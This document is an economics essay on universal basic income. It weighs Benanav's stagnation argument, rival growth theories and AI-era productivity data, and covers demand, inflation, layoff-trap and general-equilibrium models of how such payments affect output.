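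His main objection is that a basic income gives people money but lets the owners of firms decide what to invest in and where. The notes on his book quote him as saying it "would empower workers without disempowering capital". Suppose a government taxes profits to pay everyone $12,000. Some workers turn down bad jobs, so pay goes up and profits fall further. If owners respond by investing less or investing abroad, jobs and tax revenue fall, and the government has to reduce the payment. Marxists call this withdrawal of investment a capital strike.

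Giving people more money doesn't decide what work gets done. Jäger and Zamora (2020), in *The division of labour in the techno-populist age*, support Benanav with an argument from William Beveridge, who designed much of Britain's welfare state. Beveridge wrote in 1944 that money spent on drink creates work for brewers and not for miners. Benanav adds that some needs, such as public transport and clean water, are hard for individuals to meet however much money they have.

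These are good reasons to doubt that a basic income would end stagnation, but much weaker reasons not to pay one. An under-employed cleaner is better off with another $1,000 a month whether robots or foreign competition pushed down the wage. The power to refuse a bad job is also most useful in the labour market that Benanav describes, where jobs are plentiful but many are poor. Owners could withhold investment in response to any policy that cuts their profits, including his own, but they have less reason to do so if a consumption tax funds the basic income.

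Benanav accepts part of this. He told Finn that a basic income could belong to a wider programme that guarantees health care, education and housing.

### Public investment, shorter hours and his own plan

Public spending is the usual answer to slow growth, and Benanav thinks governments have already tried it. Their debts shrank relative to GDP between 1950 and 1973 and have grown since, yet growth kept slowing. In his view, the stimulus of the 1970s mainly produced inflation, and later stimulus slowed the decline in growth without reversing it. That later stimulus may have prolonged the decline by preventing a wave of bankruptcies that would have restored the surviving firms' profits.

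Rising debt is weak evidence that governments have tried hard to stimulate demand, because slow growth alone can double debt as a share of GDP. A government that borrows 3% of GDP every year ends up with debt of a little under half of GDP if the economy grows by 7% a year in money terms, and about 100% if it grows by 3%.

John Maynard Keynes made the more radical proposal that the state should largely decide how much to invest and in what. Benanav takes this seriously as an answer to stagnation but rejects it because it would put a small group of experts in charge.

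Keynes also thought that a mature economy should reduce the supply of labour instead of always trying to raise demand for it. Suppose the total hours that employers want stay the same while the number of people who want work grows by 1% a year. After ten years, a 40-hour week would have to shrink to about 36 hours for everyone to have a job. If productivity grew by 1.5% a year, each person's weekly output would still rise by about 0.5% a year, so weekly pay wouldn't have to fall. Benanav also wants to share out the necessary work, though an unemployed machinist can't cover the hours a hospital loses when its nurses work less.

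Benanav's own plan would put investment under democratic control. In *Beyond Capitalism*, the first of a series of essays from 2025 and 2026, he argues that an economy organised around efficiency stagnates once it runs out of efficiency gains. According to a summary at Exploring Economics, he would let communities weigh ecological and other goals alongside profit when they allocate money. In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), he looks for procedures that still work when people permanently disagree about what to build.

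No country has tried anything like this, so there is far less evidence for it than for a basic income. *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), a Workers' Liberty review sympathetic to his politics, criticises the 2020 book for suggesting no intermediate steps, such as nationalising the banks.

### Rival explanations of slow growth

In 2013 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, offered another explanation for slow growth, reviving the term "secular stagnation". He argued that households and firms wanted to save more than anyone wanted to invest, even when interest rates were close to zero, so total spending was too low to employ everyone. A basic income is more likely to help growth under his explanation than under the others here, since it would put money in the hands of people who spend it. His theory fits the 2010s, when inflation and interest rates were very low, but fits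 the United States in 2026 poorly, because prices are rising by 3.7% a year and interest rates are high.

Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), attributes slow growth to a shortage of great inventions. Electricity, the car and indoor plumbing transformed work and daily life between about 1870 and 1970, and that change can't be repeated. Computers gave productivity a shorter boost. If Gordon is right, a basic income could share out slowly growing output but not make it grow faster. Public control of investment could speed up growth only if it led to better inventions.

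Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown* (2020) offers a more cheerful explanation, attributing most of the American slowdown to smaller families and an ageing population, and some of it to richer people spending more on services. On this account, the causation may run the opposite way from Benanav's: output grows slowly because fewer people reach working age and total hours therefore grow slowly. Slow growth in hours would then not mean that employers lack demand for workers. The identity holds in all these theories, so it can't show which is correct. Wages are a better test, because a shortage of workers should push pay up at least as fast as productivity. In the period Benanav studied, pay lagged well behind. That counts against Vollrath's account as a full explanation of weak wages, though it may still explain much of the slow growth.

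Some critics of Brenner's overcapacity theory say that the years from 1950 to 1973 were exceptional and that growth has since returned to normal. Benanav answers that growth in many countries has fallen decade by decade, and that since 2000 it has been lower than before the postwar boom. Other critics say that new manufacturing countries are customers as well as competitors; German firms, for example, sell machines to China. Benanav accepts this but replies that growth in the rich countries as a whole has still trended downwards.

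The reviewer in Workers' Liberty asks why a theory about factories should explain the labour market when the great majority of people in rich countries work in services. A review of the same book in The Nation, *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?* (2022), contrasts the book's argument with the period after the pandemic, when employers struggled to find staff and wages rose rapidly. Weak demand for labour evidently wasn't a permanent feature of the American economy, because it ended for a while without any revival of manufacturing.

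Profits are the biggest problem for the overcapacity theory in the United States. According to the theory, firms invest too little because returns are low. But American non-financial companies earned 18.7% more profit per unit of output in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. One good year doesn't refute a theory about five decades, but these firms don't appear to be suffering from overcapacity.

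### Productivity up to late 2026

The latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). They cover only the United States, and output is measured slightly differently for the two sectors in the table.

| Growth per year | Output | Productivity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside farming, since late 2019 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
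| Businesses outside farming, latest year | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Manufacturing, since late 2019 | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.2% |
| Manufacturing, latest year | 0.8% | −0.1% | 0.9% |

Benanav is right about manufacturing, where output and productivity have hardly grown since 2019. He also claims that nothing else can drive growth when manufacturing stalls, but the rest of the economy has grown at a respectable pace without it. Business productivity grew by 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by 2.3% a year since, slightly above its average of 2.2% since 1947.

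Hours are now nearly flat, and productivity accounts for almost all the growth in output. This looks more like a mild case of rapid productivity growth than a case of slow output growth. Hours are flat partly because the labour force has been shrinking, but workers aren't benefiting as they would in a labour shortage. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the year, while productivity rose by 2.4%. The labour share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

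### Has AI ended the slowdown?

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter is a poor guide, though, and the bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. The improvement seems to have begun before generative AI could have caused it, since growth over the latest year was almost the same as the average since 2019, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

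Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. He believes that firms spent years reorganising around AI and began to benefit in 2025, when productivity growth doubled (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He has a bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. It has averaged 2.3% for almost seven years, so he will lose only if it drops below about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But winning wouldn't prove that generative AI was responsible. His colleague Daniel Rock, quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, thinks the data so far reflect the older machine learning of the 2010s.

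The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 4.1% of work hours involved generative AI in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If people got 25% more done in those hours, the increase in use would have raised output by roughly 0.4%, which is noticeable but too small to explain a doubling of productivity growth. Acemoglu would probably call 25% generous, since he told Fortune (2026) that most studies of AI and productivity use easy, well-defined tasks. However, the models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and many more people use them. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no sign of AI in the national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

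Even a boost to productivity growth might not last. American productivity grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s as firms adopted computers, but growth then slowed again. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this pattern to the light bulb, which raised productivity until every workplace had one. Inventions have longer-lasting effects if they keep leading to new inventions, as the electric motor did, or speed up research itself, as the microscope did. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI has features of both kinds. If so, it would also weaken Gordon's argument, because it would add to the supply of great inventions.

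### What Benanav says about AI

In *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (June 2025), a new preface to his book, Benanav expects generative AI to make jobs worse rather than eliminate them, by letting less skilled workers do skilled tasks and by helping managers monitor staff. His model is Uber, because satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets worthless. He also cites a well-known 2013 forecast that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to automation. By 2020, employment had grown in most of the occupations thought to be at greatest risk.

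He argued that AI can't end stagnation, partly because the models were brittle and failed at basic reasoning. That claim about the models is out of date, given the jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index during 2026. His economic argument has held up better. He endorsed a test suggested by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, under which a transformative AI would speed up growth in the world economy. American growth of 2.6% a year doesn't pass that test yet.

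Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people who do cognitive work are unemployed.

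The extreme path would refute Benanav's diagnosis, because output would be growing faster than ever while workers lost their jobs. It would also remove his reason for calling basic income an answer to the wrong problem, since the economy would be producing plenty and the gains would not be shared. But his objection about investment would become more serious, because people without jobs would depend on a payment funded by the owners of AI, who would still decide what to build and where. Those owners' share of income would have risen from 40% to 55%.

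## Would the extra spending restore growth?

The extra spending would probably not restore growth, except during a slump. A tax-funded basic income moves money from people who save a lot to people who save little, so total spending goes up. That can put idle workers and machines back to work, which raises output once but doesn't make the economy grow faster year after year. When no workers or machines are idle, the extra spending mostly raises prices or interest rates.

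Benanav thinks the trouble with growth starts in production. The people who expect a basic income to restore growth think it starts with customers.

### Ford's purchasing-power argument

The futurist Martin Ford made the case in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, and more briefly in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013). The later piece responds to the economist Paul Krugman, who had imagined a society that grows ever richer while all the gains go to the owners of the robots. Ford doubts that such a society could keep growing, because people and governments ultimately buy everything an economy makes. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP, and most consumers pay with wages. A robot that builds cars doesn't buy them, and its owner will switch it off if nobody else can afford them. Ford proposes a guaranteed minimum income, funded by more progressive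 taxes on the robots' owners and perhaps by a carbon tax.

The weak step in this argument is investment. Ford treats business purchases as a step towards selling to consumers, but building a factory or data centre is also spending, and the people who build it earn an income. Total spending falls only if the owners of the machines neither consume nor invest their extra profits, and nobody else borrows the money and spends it.

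Imas (2026) tested the argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an imaginary island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. When nets start to fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

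In the numerical version, wages are 60% of income, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy a basic 38 units whatever they earn. Together they spend 62% of all income on top of the 38, so output settles at 38 / 0.38, or 100. Then AI cuts the wage share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise basic purchases only to 40, people spend just 23.5% of income on top, and output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

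With the numbers in this example, output starts to shrink as soon as the wage share drops below 57%. But the American labour share has fallen by more than three points in recent decades while output kept rising, so something must offset the effect. The example leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, owners could keep output at 100 by investing more than half of that output, up from 15%. If they don't, output falls to about 37.

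Imas considers an outright collapse unlikely because automation would take time, rich people would find new things to want, and governments would step in before output shrank. The more realistic danger is that weak spending holds AI-driven growth below what the technology allows.

### How much a tax-funded payment adds

Let T be the yearly net cost of the basic income. Recipients spend a fraction r of each dollar they gain, and taxpayers cut their spending by a fraction t of each dollar they lose. Spending rises by r × T and falls by t × T, so the first-round effect is

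(r − t) × T.

For a payment of $1,000 a month, T is about $1.5 trillion, or 5% of American output.

| Recipients spend, per dollar gained | Taxpayers cut back, per dollar lost | Extra spending | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 60 cents | $0 | 0% |
| 60 cents | 40 cents | $300 billion | 1.0% |
| 60 cents | 20 cents | $600 billion | 1.9% |
| 90 cents | 30 cents | $900 billion | 2.9% |

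The cash trials suggest that recipients spend about 60 cents of each extra dollar. The figure for how much taxpayers cut their spending per dollar of tax is a guess, since no trial has taken money from anyone. A permanent tax probably makes people cut back more than a one-off tax would, because they can't cover it from savings forever, and that narrows the gap between what recipients add to spending and what taxpayers cut.

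The people who earn the extra money then spend some of it. If half of each round returns as spending on American goods, the $300 billion becomes $300 billion + $150 billion + $75 billion and so on, or $600 billion in total, about 2% of output. The multiplier was much larger in rural Kenya, but donors funded the transfers, so no taxpayer there had to cut back.

### A higher level, but not faster growth

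Suppose output would grow by 2% a year anyway, and that a basic income adds 2% to spending from the first year on.

| Year | Output without the payment | Output with it | Growth without | Growth with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 | 102.0 | 104.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 106.1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 108.2 | 2% | 2% |

Growth doubles from 2% to 4% for one year and then returns to 2%. The economy stays 2% larger than it would otherwise have been for as long as the payment lasts. To get another year of 4% growth, the government would have to increase the payment again.

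Even the single jump depends on idle capacity. A restaurant with empty tables and a waiter on short hours can serve more customers tomorrow, but a full one can only raise its prices or make people queue. The amount of idle capacity in a whole economy varies from year to year. In late 2026 the American evidence is mixed, because recent job cuts suggest there is some, while low unemployment and rising prices suggest there is very little.

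If lasting weak demand were the main cause of slow growth, as Summers argued in 2013, the economy would have spare capacity for years, and a basic income could keep output higher throughout that time. The gain would still be in the level of output. Growth in capacity depends on workers, equipment and ideas, which extra consumer spending affects only indirectly.

### The central bank gets a say

Congress requires the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to aim for both stable prices and high employment, which it does mainly by setting short-term interest rates. If a basic income adds $300 billion of spending to an economy that is already at capacity, the Fed will raise rates until households and firms cut other spending by roughly that much, mostly on houses, cars and equipment. Total output ends up about the same, but poorer people consume more of it and the country invests less.

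In a slump the Fed cuts interest rates, which encourages the spending that the basic income is meant to provide. The payment therefore adds most to output when rates can't go any lower.

In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), the effect of AI on output depends on how the central bank reacts. Workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners of capital like holding wealth and spend little of any extra income. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. If the economy stays at full employment, output eventually rises by about 10%. But if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate where it was, output falls by 7%. With output starting at 100, owners' income stays at 40, and because this is now 43% of output, output can only be 40 / 0.43 = 93. Each firm gains by replacing workers, but when all firms do it, they lose customers.

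If the central bank does nothing, a slump can happen without a collapse in the wage share. The investment firm Citadel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), thinks a lasting fall in demand would require far more. AI would have to spread much faster and replace nearly all labour, with no response from governments, hardly any new investment and no limit on computing power. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a small shift only by assuming a passive central bank, which is a useful benchmark but an unlikely policy. They don't predict a slump.

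Automation would make the central bank's job harder in two ways. Early on, firms want fewer workers at the current wage, so pay has to fall relative to prices for everyone to keep a job. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. Later, once firms have built the new equipment, weak consumption may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the central bank can't easily cut rates that far.

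A basic income would help with the second problem but worsen the first, because it adds spending while prices are already rising. Fornaro and Wolf prefer wage subsidies funded by a tax on owners. A subsidy also raises workers' incomes, but it pushes prices down because it makes workers cheaper to employ.

### Would abundance rule out inflation?

Elon Musk doesn't expect a basic income to cause inflation. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid in federal cheques, and wrote that AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", according to Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. Reason, a libertarian magazine, agrees that AI will push prices down but objects that people would stop working. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, a long-time supporter of basic income, calls Musk's prediction possible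 but naïve in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

Prices rise when spending grows faster than output, so a government can hand out new money without causing inflation if output grows fast enough. The remaining question is how fast output would have to grow.

Suppose the government creates the $4.1 trillion a year needed for a basic income of $1,000 a month, instead of raising it through taxes, and people spend half of it. Spending would rise by 6.5% of output in the first year, and output would have to rise by that much on top of its normal growth to keep prices steady. American businesses increased their output by 2.6% over the latest year. If a "high" basic income means $60,000 a year per person, the payments would equal 65% of current output, and the extra spending about a third.

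After the first year the extra spending is already in the economy, but the government has to keep creating $4.1 trillion every year. People will hold only so much of that money before they try to spend it. The money that the American central bank creates, meaning cash and the deposits that banks keep with it, is now about a sixth of a year's output. If output grew by 10% a year with inflation at 2%, that stock could grow by 12% a year without pushing inflation higher. The government could then create about 2% of output a year, but a basic income of $1,000 a month costs 13%. It could create more if interest rates were stuck near zero, because people are then more willing to hold money, but taxes would still have to pay for most of the basic income.

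The effect also depends on which goods become abundant. AI may make software, legal letters and tutoring almost free, while the supply of well-placed land hardly changes. Recipients in the American cash trial spent much of their extra money on food, rent and cars, so a basic income could raise rents even if average prices stayed flat.

Productivity gains don't guarantee low inflation in the short run. The early phase that Fornaro and Wolf describe combines fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation. This resembles the United States in late 2026, though inflation has other possible causes. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, has argued that AI is a powerful force for lower prices. According to the economics blog Money and Banking, a task force under Warsh is studying what technologies like AI should mean for the Fed's decisions. If Warsh is right, the Fed will have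 more room to tolerate a large new payment. Nobody could count on that yet, because the Bank of Canada's *AI Paradox* describes productivity growth in advanced economies as still subdued, and the American figures, though better, are far below 10%.

### The Roosevelt Institute's simulations

Supporters who say a basic income would grow the economy usually rely on a study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. In *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income*, Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza (2017) used a model of the US economy to test three monthly payments: $250 for each child, $500 for each adult and $1,000 for each adult. They phased the payments in over four years and compared output after eight years with a forecast without them.

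When funded by government borrowing, the child payment made the economy 0.79% larger, $500 a month made it 6.5% larger, and $1,000 a month made it 12.56% larger. The last figure, which is the one people quote, amounts to about 1.5 points of extra growth a year over the period. Growth then returns to the baseline, as in the table above. The deficit is 9.1% of GDP higher, and over eight years the government would borrow roughly half a year's output.

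When the researchers modeled the same payments as funded by taxes on households, the effect was close to zero. Their basic model treats all households as one household, which receives the money and pays the same amount back in taxes.

They then assumed that the poorest fifth of households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the richest 1% spend 30 cents. Tax-funded payments now raised output, though by much less than payments funded by borrowing. The $1,000 payment brought 1.1 million more people into the labour force, compared with roughly 4.7 million with borrowing, and raised the employment rate by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points instead of 2.1. The top 1% would pay another 35% of their income in tax, and the total tax increase would equal about 120% of all the federal tax that households paid in 2013.

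All of these results depend on the assumption that the economy has plenty of idle capacity and will not run out of it. The model has no limit on what firms can produce. In the model, neither the payments nor higher taxes lead anyone to work less, and the Fed doesn't raise interest rates in response. Nikiforos and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and accept that their results would be quite different without them.

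"Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income" (2017) predicts that paying every American adult $1,000 a month with borrowed money would make GDP 12.56% larger after eight years than it would otherwise be. The prediction depends on the economy having idle capacity, and the paper's evidence for this was that GDP in 2016 was 14% below what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast ten years earlier. That gap could equally mean that the forecast was too high. The paper was partly right, because unemployment fell well below its 2016 level over the next three years without much inflation. But 12.56% is a lot of extra output to expect from that slack. When the government borrowed heavily to send out cheques in 2020 and 2021, inflation reached 9.1% by June 2022. Broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine caused some of it, so this isn't a clean test, but it is hard to reconcile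 with a model in which a payment costing trillions a year adds less than half a point to annual inflation.

### Why firms may automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, starts from Ford's observation that workers are also customers. It then examines why firms don't limit layoffs even when they can foresee losing those customers.

Suppose five identical firms each have a set of tasks, and a worker does each task for a wage of 1. AI can do a task for 0.3, so automating it saves 0.7. Tasks get harder to automate as a firm goes on, so fitting AI into the next task has an extra cost equal to the share of tasks already automated. At 40%, that cost is 0.4.

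A worker who loses a job recovers 30% of the old wage, from a new job or from benefits, and loses the other 70%. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so each automated task reduces the five firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the old wage. The firms share customers equally, so the firm that automated the task loses a fifth of that, or 0.07, and its rivals lose the other 0.28.

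Each firm keeps automating until the next task is no longer worth it:

0.7 − 0.07 − share automated = 0, so it automates 63%.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

0.7 − 0.35 − share automated = 0, so they would automate 35%.

The next table gives the change in one firm's profit compared with a world where no firm automates, as a percentage of the firm's original wage bill.

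| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1% | −1.7% |
| This firm automates 63% | +10.0% | +2.2% |

Whatever the others do, the firm gains 3.9 points by choosing 63% automation. All five firms make this choice, and each ends up with 2.2% when it could have had 6.1%. Workers lose too, since their total income falls by 44% instead of 25%. An agreement to hold back would collapse because every firm would profit from breaking it. A single firm with no rivals would stop at 35%, while firms in a market with very many competitors would go to 70%.

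### Why a basic income changes nothing here and a tax does

Suppose the government pays a basic income out of general revenue. Employed and displaced workers receive the same amount, so every firm's sales rise by the same amount, however much it automates. If that increase equals 3% of the wage bill, every number in the table rises by 3 points. The firm still gains 3.9 points by automating more, and still automates 63%. Higher profits could also attract new firms, and with ten firms in the market, each would automate 66.5%.

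Falk and Tsoukalas warn that this result does not cover every design of basic income, and that the source of the money matters. If employers paid for the basic income through a 10% payroll tax, a worker would cost them 1.1, AI would save 0.8 per task, and each firm would automate 73% of its tasks.

A tax of 0.28 on each automated task charges the firm for the sales it takes from its rivals. The firm's calculation becomes 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35, which is the joint optimum. A proportional tax on profits fails because it reduces every number in the table by the same fraction, so the firm's best choice stays the same.

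Payments that go only to displaced workers, by contrast, reduce the sales lost to each automated task. If those workers recover 60% of their old pay instead of 30%, the loss per task falls from 0.35 to 0.2. The level of automation that is best for the firms jointly rises to 50%, while each firm acting alone automates 66%. Firms therefore automate slightly more, but their automation does less damage.

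| Policy | Each firm automates | Best for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income from general revenue | 63% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of pay | 66% | 50% |
| Automation tax of 0.28 per task | 35% | 35% |
| Automation tax of 0.20, paid to displaced workers | 45% | 45% |

The last row combines the two. Each displaced worker gets 0.20 from the tax and recovers half of the old wage, which reduces the lost sales and therefore the tax needed. Workers as a group keep 78% of their original income instead of 56%. Firms make a profit of 1.1% of the wage bill instead of 2.2%, so they would probably oppose the plan. They would gain from the 0.28 tax only if the government gave the revenue back to them.

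### What the model can't settle

In the basic model, each firm always produces the same quantity. When customers have less money, prices fall until everything sells. Output never drops, so the model doesn't measure growth, and its finding about basic income concerns how much firms automate. A basic income could leave that choice unchanged and still raise output in a slump, as Fornaro and Wolf's framework implies.

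Assuming fixed output also makes the damage look worse than it is. Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. They acknowledge a version of this when they let AI raise output, saying that their measure then understates consumers' gains.

The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they got all of it back, firms would automate the right amount. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think that case unlikely, because workers who lost jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in pay. Other changes matter less. For example, if owners spent a fifth of their profits on the firms' products, each firm's automation rate would be 62% instead of 63%.

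Little has been published so far on the automation tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers it alongside other proposals, says that writers on AI taxes haven't systematically matched each tax to the harm it is meant to fix. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad. They think a tax authority could estimate each firm's automation from payroll and purchasing records, but those records would show little when a firm automates instead of hiring more clerks.

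The layoff trap theory can be tested against profits. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so if mass layoffs came with falling profits, especially in industries with many small competitors, that would be hard to explain without the trap. So far American profits are rising strongly. An industry such as customer support could be in trouble despite the national figure, but at present the trap is only a possibility, and there is no sign that it has begun.

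## What would a basic income do to skills, investment and output in the long run?

A large basic income funded by a tax on wages would probably leave a country poorer in the long run, because people would work less, save less and spend less on their children's education. A tax on consumption would do less damage. If machines did most of the work, shorter working hours would hardly affect output, which would depend on whether the owners of the machines kept investing.

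### What sets output once a slump is over

In the long run, output depends on how many hours people work, how skilled they are, how much capital they have to work with (buildings, equipment and software), and technology. A common formula combines them like this:

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × (hours × skill)^(2/3)

If hours fall by 10%, output at first falls by only 7%, because 0.9^(2/3) is 0.93. But with fewer people to run each machine, the return on each machine falls, so firms gradually own fewer of them. Once capital has also fallen by 10%, output is down by 10%.

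A permanent payment gives people less reason to save as well as less reason to work. Someone who spends $30,000 a year and wants enough savings to live for six months without a job needs $15,000. With a basic income of $12,000 a year, they need only $9,000. This helps the saver, but savings fund investment. If everyone saves less, interest rates rise, firms buy less equipment, and wages fall because workers have less to work with. Money from abroad can replace part of the lost savings.

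The effect on skills could go either way. Cash can help parents pay for tutoring or college, but higher taxes reduce the financial return on education. If a degree adds $20,000 a year to a salary, raising the tax rate from 25% to 45% cuts the after-tax gain from $15,000 to $11,000. The same tax also reduces the take-home pay a student gives up by not working, so it mainly discourages spending on education, such as tuition.

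Economists combine these effects in general equilibrium models, in which wages, interest rates and taxes all adjust to what people do. They usually measure welfare in consumption, so a welfare loss of 5% means that people would give up 5% of their consumption to live in the economy without the reform.

### A 20% fall in output

*Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) models families across generations. Parents spend money on their children's skills and give them savings when the children turn 16. The children then decide whether to go to college, and later work, save and raise their own children. People can lose their jobs by chance and can't fully insure against it. In the model, lottery winners earn about $2 a year less for each $100 they win. This drop is close to that in the American evidence and much larger than in the Swedish evidence.

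The government pays every adult $12,000 a year in 2020 prices, on top of existing benefits, and raises taxes on wages to pay for it. The table shows the changes once the economy has settled.

| Outcome | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| Average tax on an extra dollar of wages | +34.7 points |
| Hours worked | −21.3% |
| Parents' spending on their children's skills | −11.5% |
| Share of people who go to college | −4.3% |
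| Capital | −26.9% |
| Output | −19.9% |

The tax rate rises by 28.6 points at first, then has to rise further because people earn and save less and the government collects less from its other taxes. Lost capital accounts for half of the fall in output, and lost labour for the rest. Skills change slowly, and lower skills reduce the average worker's productivity by only 1.3%.

Inequality in after-tax income, measured by the variance of its logarithm, halves, and the chance that a child born into the poorest fifth will leave it rises from 66% to 69%. But only 26.5% of adults are better off when the payment starts. They include many of the least skilled, who as a group gain 1.7%. The average adult loses 6%, people born that year lose 12.8%, and people born after the economy has settled lose 22.3%.

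Daruich and Fernández also simulated giving the payment to a single generation, to separate the effect of the cash from that of the tax. Without a tax to fund it, parents spent 6.7% more on their children's skills. When that generation was taxed to fund its own payments, parents spent 3.2% less, because the tax outweighed the benefit of the cash.

The 20% figure is probably too high for a $12,000 payment today. The model uses incomes from the year 2000, so the payment costs 18% of output. Incomes and prices have risen since then, so paying $12,000 to every American adult now would cost about 10% of output. The tax increase would be much smaller, and the loss would probably be 10% of output or less.

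The result also depends on how much more people work when their pay rises. The main version assumes that a temporary 10% rise in pay makes people work 5% more. If they work only 3.3% more, the loss to future generations falls from 22.3% to 11.7%. The model may also understate how much money helps poor children. Research on an American tax credit found that an extra $1,000 a year raised test scores by about 4% of a standard deviation, while the model gives 1% to 3% for most low-income families. But Baby's First Years found no effect of cash on children at age four, so the model could instead overstate the benefit.

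### Funding it with a consumption tax

When Daruich and Fernández fund the same payment with a consumption tax, every generation gains on average. They attribute this to the change in taxation rather than the payment. In their model, shifting taxes from wages toward consumption helps future generations even without a basic income, and adding one makes that gain smaller.

*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2019; updated 2024) models replacing the main American income-support programmes with $12,000 a year per household, paid for by raising a consumption tax from 4.3% to 23.6%. Output falls by 7.8% and capital by 5.4%, and the share of people with a job falls from 78% to about 73%. People born after the economy settles still gain 3.9%, because their income is more secure. Households with children lose 0.8%, since a family of four receives the same payment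 as a single person.

Luduvice also tests a much smaller payment that costs about as much as the programmes it replaces. Output rises by 13.6% and employment rises from 78% to 90%. Existing benefits shrink as people earn or save more, so abolishing them removes a disincentive to work and save. The poorest people also lose income and have to work. The size of the employment increase is hard to believe. It depends on assuming a large fixed cost of having a job, such as commuting. Without that cost, output rises by only 2.3% and the average person is worse off. Finland's experiment, which let unemployed people keep their payments after finding work, didn't raise employment.

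*Universal Basic Income and Progressive Consumption Taxes* (Conesa, Li and Li, 2020) models a basic income that divides the money now spent on targeted benefits equally, giving each working-age household $2,488 a year. If the government keeps the income tax, output hardly changes. If it also replaces income taxes with consumption taxes that are lower on food, rent and other basics, output rises by 11.6% and capital by 38.9%, so the growth comes from the tax reform. Even with that reform, households without a college graduate lose 7.7%, because the poorest fifth had been receiving as much as $4,838 in targeted benefits.

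| Model | Payment | Tax that adjusts | Output | Capital | Welfare of future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daruich and Fernández | $12,000 per adult, added to benefits | Wages | −19.9% | −26.9% | −22.3% |
| Luduvice, large | $12,000 per household, replaces benefits | Consumption | −7.8% | −5.4% | +3.9% |
| Luduvice, small | Costs about the same as current benefits | Consumption | +13.6% | +15.1% | +2.8% |
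| Conesa and colleagues | $2,488 per household, replaces benefits | Wages | +0.1% | 0.0% | −9.1% |
| Conesa and colleagues | $2,488 per household, replaces benefits | Consumption, no income tax | +11.6% | +38.9% | −5.9% |

Conesa and colleagues found that payments of $10,000 to $20,000 per household, funded by consumption taxes, benefit both graduates and non-graduates in the long run. People alive when the policy is introduced fare worse, partly because the new tax also falls on their existing savings. The payment that is best for the current population on average, $25,000, makes only 23.5% of them better off. The results are less favorable in the published version, Conesa, Li and Li (2023), *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income*, where every reform leaves the vast majority of current households worse off and the losses grow with the size of the payment.

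### Flat taxes and entrepreneurs

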